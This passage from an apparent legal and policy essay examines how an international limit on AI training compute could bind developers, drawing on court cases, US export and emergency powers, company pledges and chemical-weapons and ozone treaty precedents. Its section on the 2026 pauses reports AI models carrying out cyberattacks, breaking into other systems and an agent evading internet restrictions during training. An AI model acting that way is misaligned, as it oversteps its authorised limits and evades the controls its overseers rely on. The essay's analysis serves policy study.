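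Claimants may do better by suing the government. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, the low end of the range widely accepted by climate scientists and governments for industrialised countries. In January 2026 the District Court in The Hague ruled for Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. According to Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*, the court assessed the state's human rights duties against the Paris Agreement and other climate treaties. It gave the state eighteen months to put absolute emission targets into national law. The state appealed, but Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reports that in November the appeal court told it to continue with binding targets. A similar order about AI would help supporters of an agreement, but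 developers would have no binding duties under it until the government changed the law.

A more detailed statute can also make a claim against a company easier. Campaigners sued the French oil company TotalEnergies under a 2017 law that requires large companies to plan how to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) uses the ruling to ask whether legislators will act as well. Parliament had already imposed a duty on the company, so the judges did not need to derive one from human rights treaties.

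### The Slovak brown bears

The EU's Court of Justice requires judges to interpret EU legislation, as far as possible, consistently with the agreements that the EU has joined. National courts must do the same with national rules in areas that EU law covers, even if the agreement has no direct effect.

The leading example, case C-240/09, began when a Slovak environmental group wanted to take part in official proceedings about hunting brown bears, which EU law protects. Slovak officials refused to treat the group as a party, which also prevented it from challenging their decisions in court. The group relied on the Aarhus Convention, an agreement on public participation in environmental decisions. The Convention requires those who join it to give members of the public a way to challenge breaches of environmental law, provided those members meet any criteria in national law.

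In 2011 the Court of Justice held that this clause did not have direct effect, because it depended on further national rules. But it told the Slovak court to interpret its procedural rules "to the fullest extent possible" so that the group could bring its challenge. In a 2017 case about an Austrian ski resort's permit to take river water for making snow, the Court of Justice went further. It held that if a national judge could not interpret a restriction on environmental groups in line with the Convention, the judge might have to set the restriction aside. That holding also relied on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights.

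Both cases helped people get into court to enforce existing environmental rules, but neither created a new limit on what a company could do. An AI agreement could similarly promise citizens or competing developers a way to challenge unlawful training runs. Courts in the EU might then let them sue, but would still need a rule prohibiting the training run.

### Where interpretation has to stop

A judge cannot use a treaty to replace clear words in a statute. For example, a court could not read the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as 10^24, even if the EU had ratified the example agreement. The Supreme Court of Canada applied the same limit in a 2022 dispute over royalties for online music, saying that courts should consider a relevant treaty even if the statute looks clear, but cannot use it to override what the legislature evidently meant.

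The rule is stricter in criminal cases. In 1984 inspectors found that a café business in the Dutch city of Nijmegen stocked a drink labelled as mineral water that was tap water with added carbon dioxide. An EU directive restricted the name to water from an approved natural source, but the Netherlands had missed the deadline for writing it into national law. Prosecutors asked the court to read an older food regulation in light of the directive. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), the Court of Justice held that a directive cannot by itself create criminal liability or make it more serious, and that consistent interpretation must respect legal certainty. A prosecutor who tried to use an AI treaty to broaden an existing offence would face the same objection.

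Courts can also be too slow. The Shell case will have taken about nine years if the Supreme Court rules in 2027, and *Vishaka* came five years after the attack on Bhanwari Devi. A developer with 10,000 H100s could pass the example agreement's limit in little more than a day. Dutch judges can issue provisional orders within weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but only if someone knows about the training run and brings a case. An order would normally bind only the company before the court, so its competitors could continue until someone sued them too. Judges in different countries might also interpret the same treaty differently.

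### A developer above the limit

Suppose a developer plans to use 3×10^24 FLOP in a country that has ratified the example agreement but passed no statute to implement it. A court's options would depend on which existing law claimants relied on.

The strongest basis would be an open term in an AI statute, such as a duty to take "appropriate" measures against serious risks. If a regulator decided that a training run at three times the treaty's compute limit breached this duty, a court could use the agreement to support that reading. The court could at most uphold an order or fine that the statute already allowed. The developer could reply that the legislature had chosen a flexible standard and that its safety measures were appropriate at any scale. This reply would be weaker if the legislature had passed the statute after the agreement, to carry out its general aims. If the statute contained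 a different compute threshold, the developer would probably win.

A court would have less power when reviewing an official's discretion. For example, the developer might need planning permission for a new data centre. If the planning officer ignored the agreement when granting it, a Canadian court following *Baker* might set the permission aside and tell the officer to decide again. An Australian court might once have required a warning and a hearing under *Teoh*, but probably would not now. A court in the United Kingdom would usually let the permission stand if the officer had a tenable reason for thinking it consistent with the agreement. None of these courts would normally order the officer to refuse permission, and the developer could meanwhile train the model at a site it already had.

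If the developer were in India, campaigners could ask the Supreme Court to fill the gap as it did in *Vishaka*. They would have to argue that the run threatened a constitutional right, probably the right to life. At the extreme, the court could issue binding guidelines that required developers to report large runs or stay below the limit until Parliament acted. That is a remote possibility, because the *Vishaka* guidelines on sexual harassment addressed a well-documented harm to identifiable people and had the government's support. The Nestlé tax case also shows that the court does not treat every ratified treaty as a source of domestic rules.

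Under a general duty of care, a Dutch court could order the developer not to start the run and impose a daily penalty for disobeying. This is the most powerful remedy available without a new statute, but whether a court would grant it depends heavily on the Supreme Court's decision about Shell. If the Supreme Court rules that judges cannot attach any number to a company's duty of care, the agreement's precision will be of little help. If it only upholds the finding that the evidence for 45% was too uncertain, claimants could argue that governments removed the uncertainty by agreeing on 10^24.

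An English or American negligence claim would be more likely to succeed after someone had been harmed. If criminals used the finished model to disable a hospital's computers, an injured patient could cite the treaty as evidence that the developer had taken an unreasonable risk. The patient would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the excessive training contributed to the harm. The developer might answer that a model trained with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP would have been just as useful to the criminals. If the patient won, the usual remedy would be damages, which could make other developers more careful but would come too late to stop the training run.

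## The case that existing powers and company pledges are enough

A government does not need a new statute to stop an AI developer if an existing one already gives it the power to do so. Over the past 75 years Congress has given presidents and federal departments broad powers over exports, defence production and dealings with foreigners, mostly without AI in mind. On this view, an international AI agreement could work without further legislation, because the government would use these powers against the most dangerous activities and companies would carry out much of the rest of the agreement because they had promised to.

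In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted one developer by order and another by request.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems. Developers of the most capable models could then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The administration had considered 90 days but shortened the period after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

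A developer that declines to take part in this testing breaks no rule, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this could leave gaps. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that they had still not published it. Another government therefore could not read the terms when trying to judge whether American developers were under control.

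Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such choice. It sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the company's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to involve a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

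The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act and its regulations, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as this. Wilful breaches of export rules can carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, so Anthropic had a strong reason to comply, although it publicly disagreed.

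The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Someone abroad who uses Fable receives its answers but not the model itself, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions in which Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, but the letter was written as if the department already had it. One of the rules cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country.

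Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could ask a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that existing rules do not favour this argument. For example, they let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

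An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Three days later, the department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

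Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI agreed, though it said it preferred to release models differently, and announced a general release for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official then denied that the government had cleared anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and citing the June executive order.

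The order's text is narrower than the official suggested. It states that its section on frontier models does not *authorise* mandatory licensing, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to obtain a licence under the export statute without contradicting the order.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their models within days, Anthropic under threat of prosecution and OpenAI without any legal duty to do so. This is good evidence that a determined administration can act much faster than Congress. It is weaker evidence that requests alone work, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. However, the source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

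ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and recommends that Congress replace it with public, enforceable rules. Anthropic also wants a statute. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Using these powers to enforce a training limit

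Both June episodes concerned who could use a finished model. The example agreement would restrict training, which the same powers cover less well. Suppose the United States has joined the agreement, Congress has passed no law to implement it, and a developer in California starts a training run of 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit.

Export law does not obviously apply to an American company training a model in an American data centre. The Commerce Department could hinder the training by requiring licences for the developer's foreign employees, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. It could also restrict foreign sales of the finished model, which might make the training less worthwhile. But the developer could still lawfully train the model with American staff and sell it to American customers.

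The Defense Production Act of 1950 would be more useful for finding out about the run. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let presidents prioritize military orders and allocate scarce materials, but it also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden relied on that power for the 10^26 FLOP reporting rule in his 2023 executive order. A similar rule could give officials enough notice to go to court before a run finished.

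But the thresholds would have to be far lower. Biden's order set a threshold a hundred times the limit in the first clause. It also covered computing clusters equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, on the same assumptions as before, while the third clause covers clusters equivalent to more than 16.

A president might go further and try to use the Act's allocation power to direct chips away from the training run, though that would be an odd use of a statute meant to increase production. The Act also allows control of the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defence, and Congress has to renew most of its provisions periodically.

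Emergency economic powers have a different gap, since they are poorly suited to stopping a prohibited run by a domestic company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That might stop a foreign company from renting American chips for a prohibited run. The Harvard Law Review essay considers IEEPA a weaker legal basis than export law even for the Anthropic order, partly because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials".

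None of these statutes clearly lets officials order a university to move its chips into a monitored facility, as the third clause would require. The second clause would require that inspectors have a right to watch training as it happens, which a duty to report to the government does not give them.

The government can also apply pressure as a customer, though its purchases are small compared with the industry. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's defence award at $200 million, whereas by May its annualised revenue was more than $47 billion.

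The courts split over these measures. In August a federal judge struck down one designation and an instruction that other defence contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In September an appeals court upheld a second designation under another statute, which let the department keep removing the company's products from its own systems. In this dispute the government was penalising a developer for keeping restrictions on its models. Another administration could use its purchases to reward developers that followed an AI agreement, but the same power can be used to encourage or discourage restraint.

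### Agreements that a president makes alone

A president could also conclude the AI agreement as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate. American courts have sometimes given such agreements considerable force in domestic law.

After Iran released 52 American hostages in 1981, the United States kept its side of the bargain by ending lawsuits against Iran in American courts and sending the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company owed more than $3 million for work on Iranian nuclear power, challenged the move and lost in the Supreme Court. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed the president to cancel court orders freezing Iranian property, and that Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle claims with foreign governments. An executive agreement and an existing statute were together enough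 to change a private company's legal position.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) extended this reasoning to state law. California required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families recover unpaid claims. Meanwhile, President Clinton reached an agreement with Germany under which a German foundation would handle such claims. Although the agreement did not say that it overrode state law, the Court held, by five to four, that California's statute was unenforceable because it interfered with the president's foreign policy.

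An AI agreement might similarly displace a stricter state law, for example if California tried to ban a kind of training that the president had agreed with China to permit. It would be much harder to use *Garamendi* to bind a developer, because the agreement in that case helped insurers escape a duty. Dames & Moore lost a lawsuit, but the government didn't restrict what it could build. In *Medellín*, the Court described these decisions as a narrow group concerned with settling claims.

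A 1953 case about seed potatoes is closer to the developer's situation. In 1948 Canada agreed to let its exporters send seed potatoes to the United States only if the American importer promised not to divert them for use as food. One importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., made that promise but sold potatoes to a grocery chain, and the US government sued it for damages. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, partly because the president had not followed the procedure Congress had already set by statute for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds, which left the appeals court's reasoning unsettled. That reasoning still suggests that a president would struggle to enforce an AI agreement against a developer without authority from Congress.

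### The courts and the next president

The general limit on presidential power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel during the Korean War, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court held that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power. Justice Robert Jackson added an explanation, still used by courts, that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, weakest when he acts against its wishes, and uncertain where Congress has said nothing.

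An order to stop a training run would probably fall into the uncertain area if it were based only on an executive agreement. The president's legal position would be weaker if Congress had recently considered a training limit and rejected it. The steel companies won partly because Congress had declined five years earlier to give presidents the power Truman claimed.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court showed that it would also read emergency statutes closely. Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world, relying on a clause that lets presidents "regulate" importation. The Court held by six to three that this did not include a power to tax imports, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The ruling left in place the president's power to block foreign transactions, which the statute expressly mentions. But since the Court did not read "regulate" to include tariffs,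 it might well refuse to read a statute about exports or steel production as authorizing a limit on AI training.

In June, Anthropic complied within hours, and Commerce withdrew its letter a week after the customer sued. A legally weak order can therefore be effective if it is short-lived. An agreement meant to last decades would give developers time to challenge it and a much stronger incentive to do so.

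Even a lawful order may not survive a change of government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on large training runs. In May his Commerce Department said it would drop a Biden rule controlling exports of chips and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). International commitments can change just as quickly. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026.

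A later Congress can repeal a statute too, but the repeal has to pass both houses and usually needs the president's signature. This difficulty matters to other parties to an AI agreement, which might be giving up their own most advanced training in return.

### What companies have promised

Company pledges do not depend on these powers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds.

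Taken literally, that promise is stricter than anything in the Council of Europe's convention, because it covers development and includes a commitment to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, and the commitments include no penalty for missing it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces it, describes four "layers of controls and audits":

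- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. It contains no penalty. When reporters asked whether it was binding, Trump said "morally", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

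The accord also sets no limit on training, so a developer could satisfy all four layers and still train a model at a thousand times the example agreement's threshold. The accord might still help with an agreement, because outside auditors and board committees could check compliance with a training limit if the companies adopted one. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

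Supporters of self-regulation can point to companies' cooperation with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, including unreleased ones. Under their agreements with CAISI, the companies frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that officials could test them properly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading companies "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

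### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company uses it to reassure the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer falsely advertises that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, the FTC could bring a case without an AI-specific statute.

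The FTC has done this with privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had broken that order. The initial order matters because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement alone. It also makes the promise much harder to abandon, because the company then owes a legal duty to the government.

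Training limits would be harder to protect this way. A pledge to "implement robust internal controls" is too vague for most breaches to be obvious, and the FTC would have to show that consumers cared about the promise. A pledge to stay below 10^24 FLOP would be precise, but a developer could announce that it was ending the pledge and start a larger run the same day. If the announcement was honest, it would be difficult to call that run deceptive.

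The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. This power might help after an AI system has stolen people's data, but a training run inside a laboratory may not have injured any consumer yet.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the agency had not yet said whether it had found any violations. By mid-October it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, legal demands for information. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, these covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency reportedly planned to seek testimony from senior executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI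 under consumer protection laws the day before.

The inquiry could establish how far safety promises bind a developer, but it could also end with no case or with a settlement that leaves the question open.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence for relying on companies is that two developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations,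 after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI stopped again in September after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

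No regulator had ordered the two companies to stop training, and these decisions must have been costly, since both were competing for customers and investors. Their decisions are evidence against the claim that developers will never slow down unless a statute forces them to.

But legal duties may have influenced the companies. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime in the United States, and victims can sue. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to consider the risk of losing customers, the FTC's inquiry, and the chance that Congress would respond to another incident. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these mattered, or whether the Seoul commitments affected the decisions.

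The pauses also differed from what an agreement would require. Each followed an incident that embarrassed the company, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply even to a developer whose models had caused no problems. The companies chose which work to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

A company can withdraw even a longer commitment, as Anthropic did. In 2023 it pledged to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed this pledge from its safety policy, and would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. No court or regulator could have stopped the change. Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. Companies can therefore do either less or more than they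 pledge.

ARI sees a wider pattern in which all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. Supporters of pledges could reply that an international agreement would remove Anthropic's reason for retreating, because a company would lose less by keeping its word if rivals in the United States and China had accepted the same limit. This is a fair point, but it holds only if each developer believes the others will comply. An American company might accept the risk if it trusted inspectors to catch a Chinese rival breaking the limit, but would be less likely to if the rival had only made a promise.

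### Critics of AI treaties in general

Some critics think governments should not rely on AI safety treaties. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, argued in 2023 that global control of AI would be unworkable and could require intrusive worldwide surveillance. He thought the governments with the most to gain from powerful AI would evade the rules, and that flexible standards and existing law would be safer than a global regulator.

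If he is right about evasion, domestic legislation could leave the countries that pass it worse off. A statute would hold an American developer to the limit while a secret military project elsewhere ignored it. An executive order or a pledge would at least be easier to drop once the cheating was discovered.

Some general evidence supports pessimism about treaties. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in 2022 and concluded that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the main exceptions. They also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make treaties more effective. These findings count against an AI treaty made only of promises and against relying on company pledges to carry one out. They apply less to a treaty backed by chip inspections and penalties, which Thierer would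 oppose for other reasons.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more recent proposal would build compliance into the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states could agree to deploy only AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that refuse to breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would check its plan against the treaty's terms, and it would decline if a government told it to do something the treaty prohibited.

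Such an agent might, for example, manage a country's stock of AI chips and refuse to assign them to an unlawful training run. This could reassure other governments if they could verify how the agent worked and agree on how it should interpret unclear terms.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. A state can put conditions on the agents it buys or builds without placing new duties on the public. Extending the proposal to private developers would bring back the problem of how to bind them, because a company in California would need some obligation to use treaty-following agents. A government contract could create that obligation for systems the government buys, but binding a developer that trains models for other customers would require a different legal duty.

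An agent that refused to violate the treaty would also limit only its own actions, not how a company had trained it. A developer could use far more than 10^24 FLOP to build an agent that then followed the treaty. If the company relied on such agents to run its training, they might refuse to start the next run above the limit, but the company could retrain them or start the run by hand.

The technology may not be ready for this role. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within much simpler limits, and in several of the year's other incidents, agents got around restrictions their developers had set. Until developers can build agents that reliably respect such restrictions, a government would be unwise to accept another state's treaty-following agents as proof that the state is complying.

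## What happened when other treaties had to reach private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest existing parallel to a frontier AI agreement, because it subjects private factories to international inspection. Some chemicals used in weapons are also used in inks, plastics and pesticides, so governments that wanted to ban the weapons had to monitor companies with no interest in making them. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. The United States ratified it more than two and a half years before applying it to American industry, and the delay shows how much the treaty could do without national rules.

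### Thirty-two months without rules for industry

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party promises never to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures to implement its obligations". In particular, it must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids the party itself to do, and it must pass criminal laws for this purpose. Japanese extremists showed that private groups were a real danger when they released sarin gas in 1994 and 1995.

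The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals and open them to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, and its first industry declarations were due that July, but no law yet required companies to supply the information. President Clinton signed the implementing act in October 1998 and in June 1999 told agencies to draft regulations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which set out what companies had to report and when they had to admit inspectors, took effect on 30 December 1999. Companies had until the end of March 2000 to file, so the first declarations would reach the OPCW nearly three years late.

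The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 but moved some of those inspections to other countries when the American declarations did not arrive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Other parties resented that their own companies faced more inspections than American companies did. An AI inspectorate that could not enter data centres in California might likewise spend its time on developers in countries that had passed the necessary laws.

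American chemical companies were not resisting the treaty, and their main trade association had campaigned for ratification. The missing declarations therefore count against the idea that a cooperative industry can replace legislation, though companies had little reason to volunteer commercial information before the government had written rules to protect it.

The government could carry out other parts of the treaty in the meantime. It declared its own weapons and admitted inspectors to military sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, notes that the departments of State and Commerce put the treaty's export restrictions into effect under their existing export powers. But the government lacked the power to make private companies report their activities and the power to make them admit inspectors. The second and third clauses of the example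 agreement would depend on the same two powers.

Fourteen of the 32 months of delay came after Clinton signed the statute. Even then, the Commerce Department planned to host only one inspection team at a time and to leave at least a week between inspections, citing its budget, its staffing and companies' trade secrets. An AI statute that left the reporting rules for later could face a similar delay.

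The Convention clearly changed what American chemical companies did. They began filing declarations and receiving inspectors once the rules required it. It is much harder to show that the law stopped any of them from making weapons, which they had little reason to do. An AI limit would be a harder test because it would prohibit something developers already do and expect to profit from.

Many other parties have been slower to legislate than the United States. By the OPCW's count in the early 2020s, roughly 120 of the 193 parties had laws covering all the basic measures, about the same proportion as under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty. Governments evidently do not always legislate, even when a treaty explicitly requires it. But many of the parties without complete laws have little chemical industry, so the count may overstate the gap. For an AI agreement, the laws of the few countries with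 frontier developers or large data centres would matter most.

### Getting inspectors through the gate

American constitutional law generally requires a warrant to inspect a business without its owner's consent, even when the inspectors come from The Hague. Under the 1998 Act, officials must first ask for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant.

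Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, a judge can issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The government mainly has to show that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors chose it by neutral standards. The president gave the Department of Commerce the authority to obtain and carry out these warrants (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1999). Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty, originally up to $25,000 for each violation. The act also provides criminal penalties and the loss of export privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons.

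The rules are stricter for a "challenge" inspection, which a country can request if it suspects another of cheating. If the owner refuses entry, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. That could be a serious obstacle if the accusing country's evidence came from spies or satellites and it did not want to show it to an American judge. The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Arms-control specialists warned at the time that other governments could claim the same exception.

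Administrative warrants would suit an AI agreement fairly well for data centres that the government already knew about, because the number of chips at a site is a neutral standard. A hidden cluster would be more difficult, because officials would need evidence of its location and might need it quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention can allow a host government up to 108 hours after a challenge inspection team arrives in the country before it must give access to the site. A large developer could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit well before then.

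Congress could reduce this problem by making continuous monitoring a condition of a licence to run a large cluster. American courts also allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but only where the law limits what inspectors may do and when. It is uncertain whether frontier AI would qualify. Either approach would need a statute, and a court would probably expect it to cover inspections in some detail.

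### A criminal ban that copied the treaty

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's baby. Over the following months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

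Prosecutors could bring the charge because Congress had largely copied the Convention's definitions into the 1998 Act. The Act defined a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that could cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and Bond's purpose was not peaceful. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned her chemical weapons conviction. Six justices held that a court would need clearer language from Congress before reading the Act to cover a purely local assault. The majority observed that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

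The ruling narrowed the Act but kept its main use. The majority said the federal government could still prosecute assassination, terrorism and acts that might cause mass suffering. One man earlier prosecuted under the Act had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people. The majority declined to decide exactly what the Convention covered, because Bond's guilt depended on the statute.

The other three justices thought the Act did cover her conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, they would have held that the treaty power did not authorize the federal government to punish it. The Court did not consider whether Congress could punish her under its power over interstate commerce, because the government had dropped that argument.

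A frontier developer would have difficulty using *Bond* to escape a clear limit on commercial training, because such training is neither local nor traditionally policed by the states. The chip clause is more vulnerable to a *Bond* challenge. Its limit of 16 H100s could cover a small university laboratory, and a judge might hesitate to imprison a professor under general wording taken from a treaty about superintelligence. Congress could avoid that challenge by stating clearly which owners the ban covers and what penalties apply to small ones.

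### A limit that changes after the law passes

The United States did not need a new statute to start carrying out the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used an existing power under the Clean Air Act to issue rules implementing the Protocol's limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and foams. DuPont, the largest producer, announced the same year that it would stop making CFCs. Congress added a fuller system in 1990, in Title VI of the Clean Air Act. Title VI set dates for ending production, let the EPA divide the shrinking quantities among producers, and required the agency to speed up the phase-out if the treaty's timetable became stricter.

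Title VI defines the Protocol to include formal amendments, once they are in force, and "adjustments", which let the parties tighten the timetable for a chemical without each country ratifying the change. But the definition does not mention "decisions", through which the parties settle many details at their meetings.

Those decisions led to a lawsuit over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. In 1997 the parties agreed on an adjustment that would end its production in developed countries by 2005. Congress responded in October 1998, in the same spending law that contained the chemical weapons act. It told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. Later, stricter versions of the schedule would therefore not bind American companies unless Congress changed the law again.

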